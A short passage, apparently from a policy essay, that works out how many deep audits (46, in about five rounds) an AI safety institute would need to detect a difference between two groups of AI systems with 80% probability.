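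If the deep audits were accurate, auditing about 23 systems from each side would give the institute an 80% chance of detecting that difference. That is 46 audits, or about five rounds. AISI had tested a little over 30 models in total when DSIT published its annual report. A single institute would need years to audit 46 newly released models, but it could complete 46 audits much sooner by testing different deployments of the same model.
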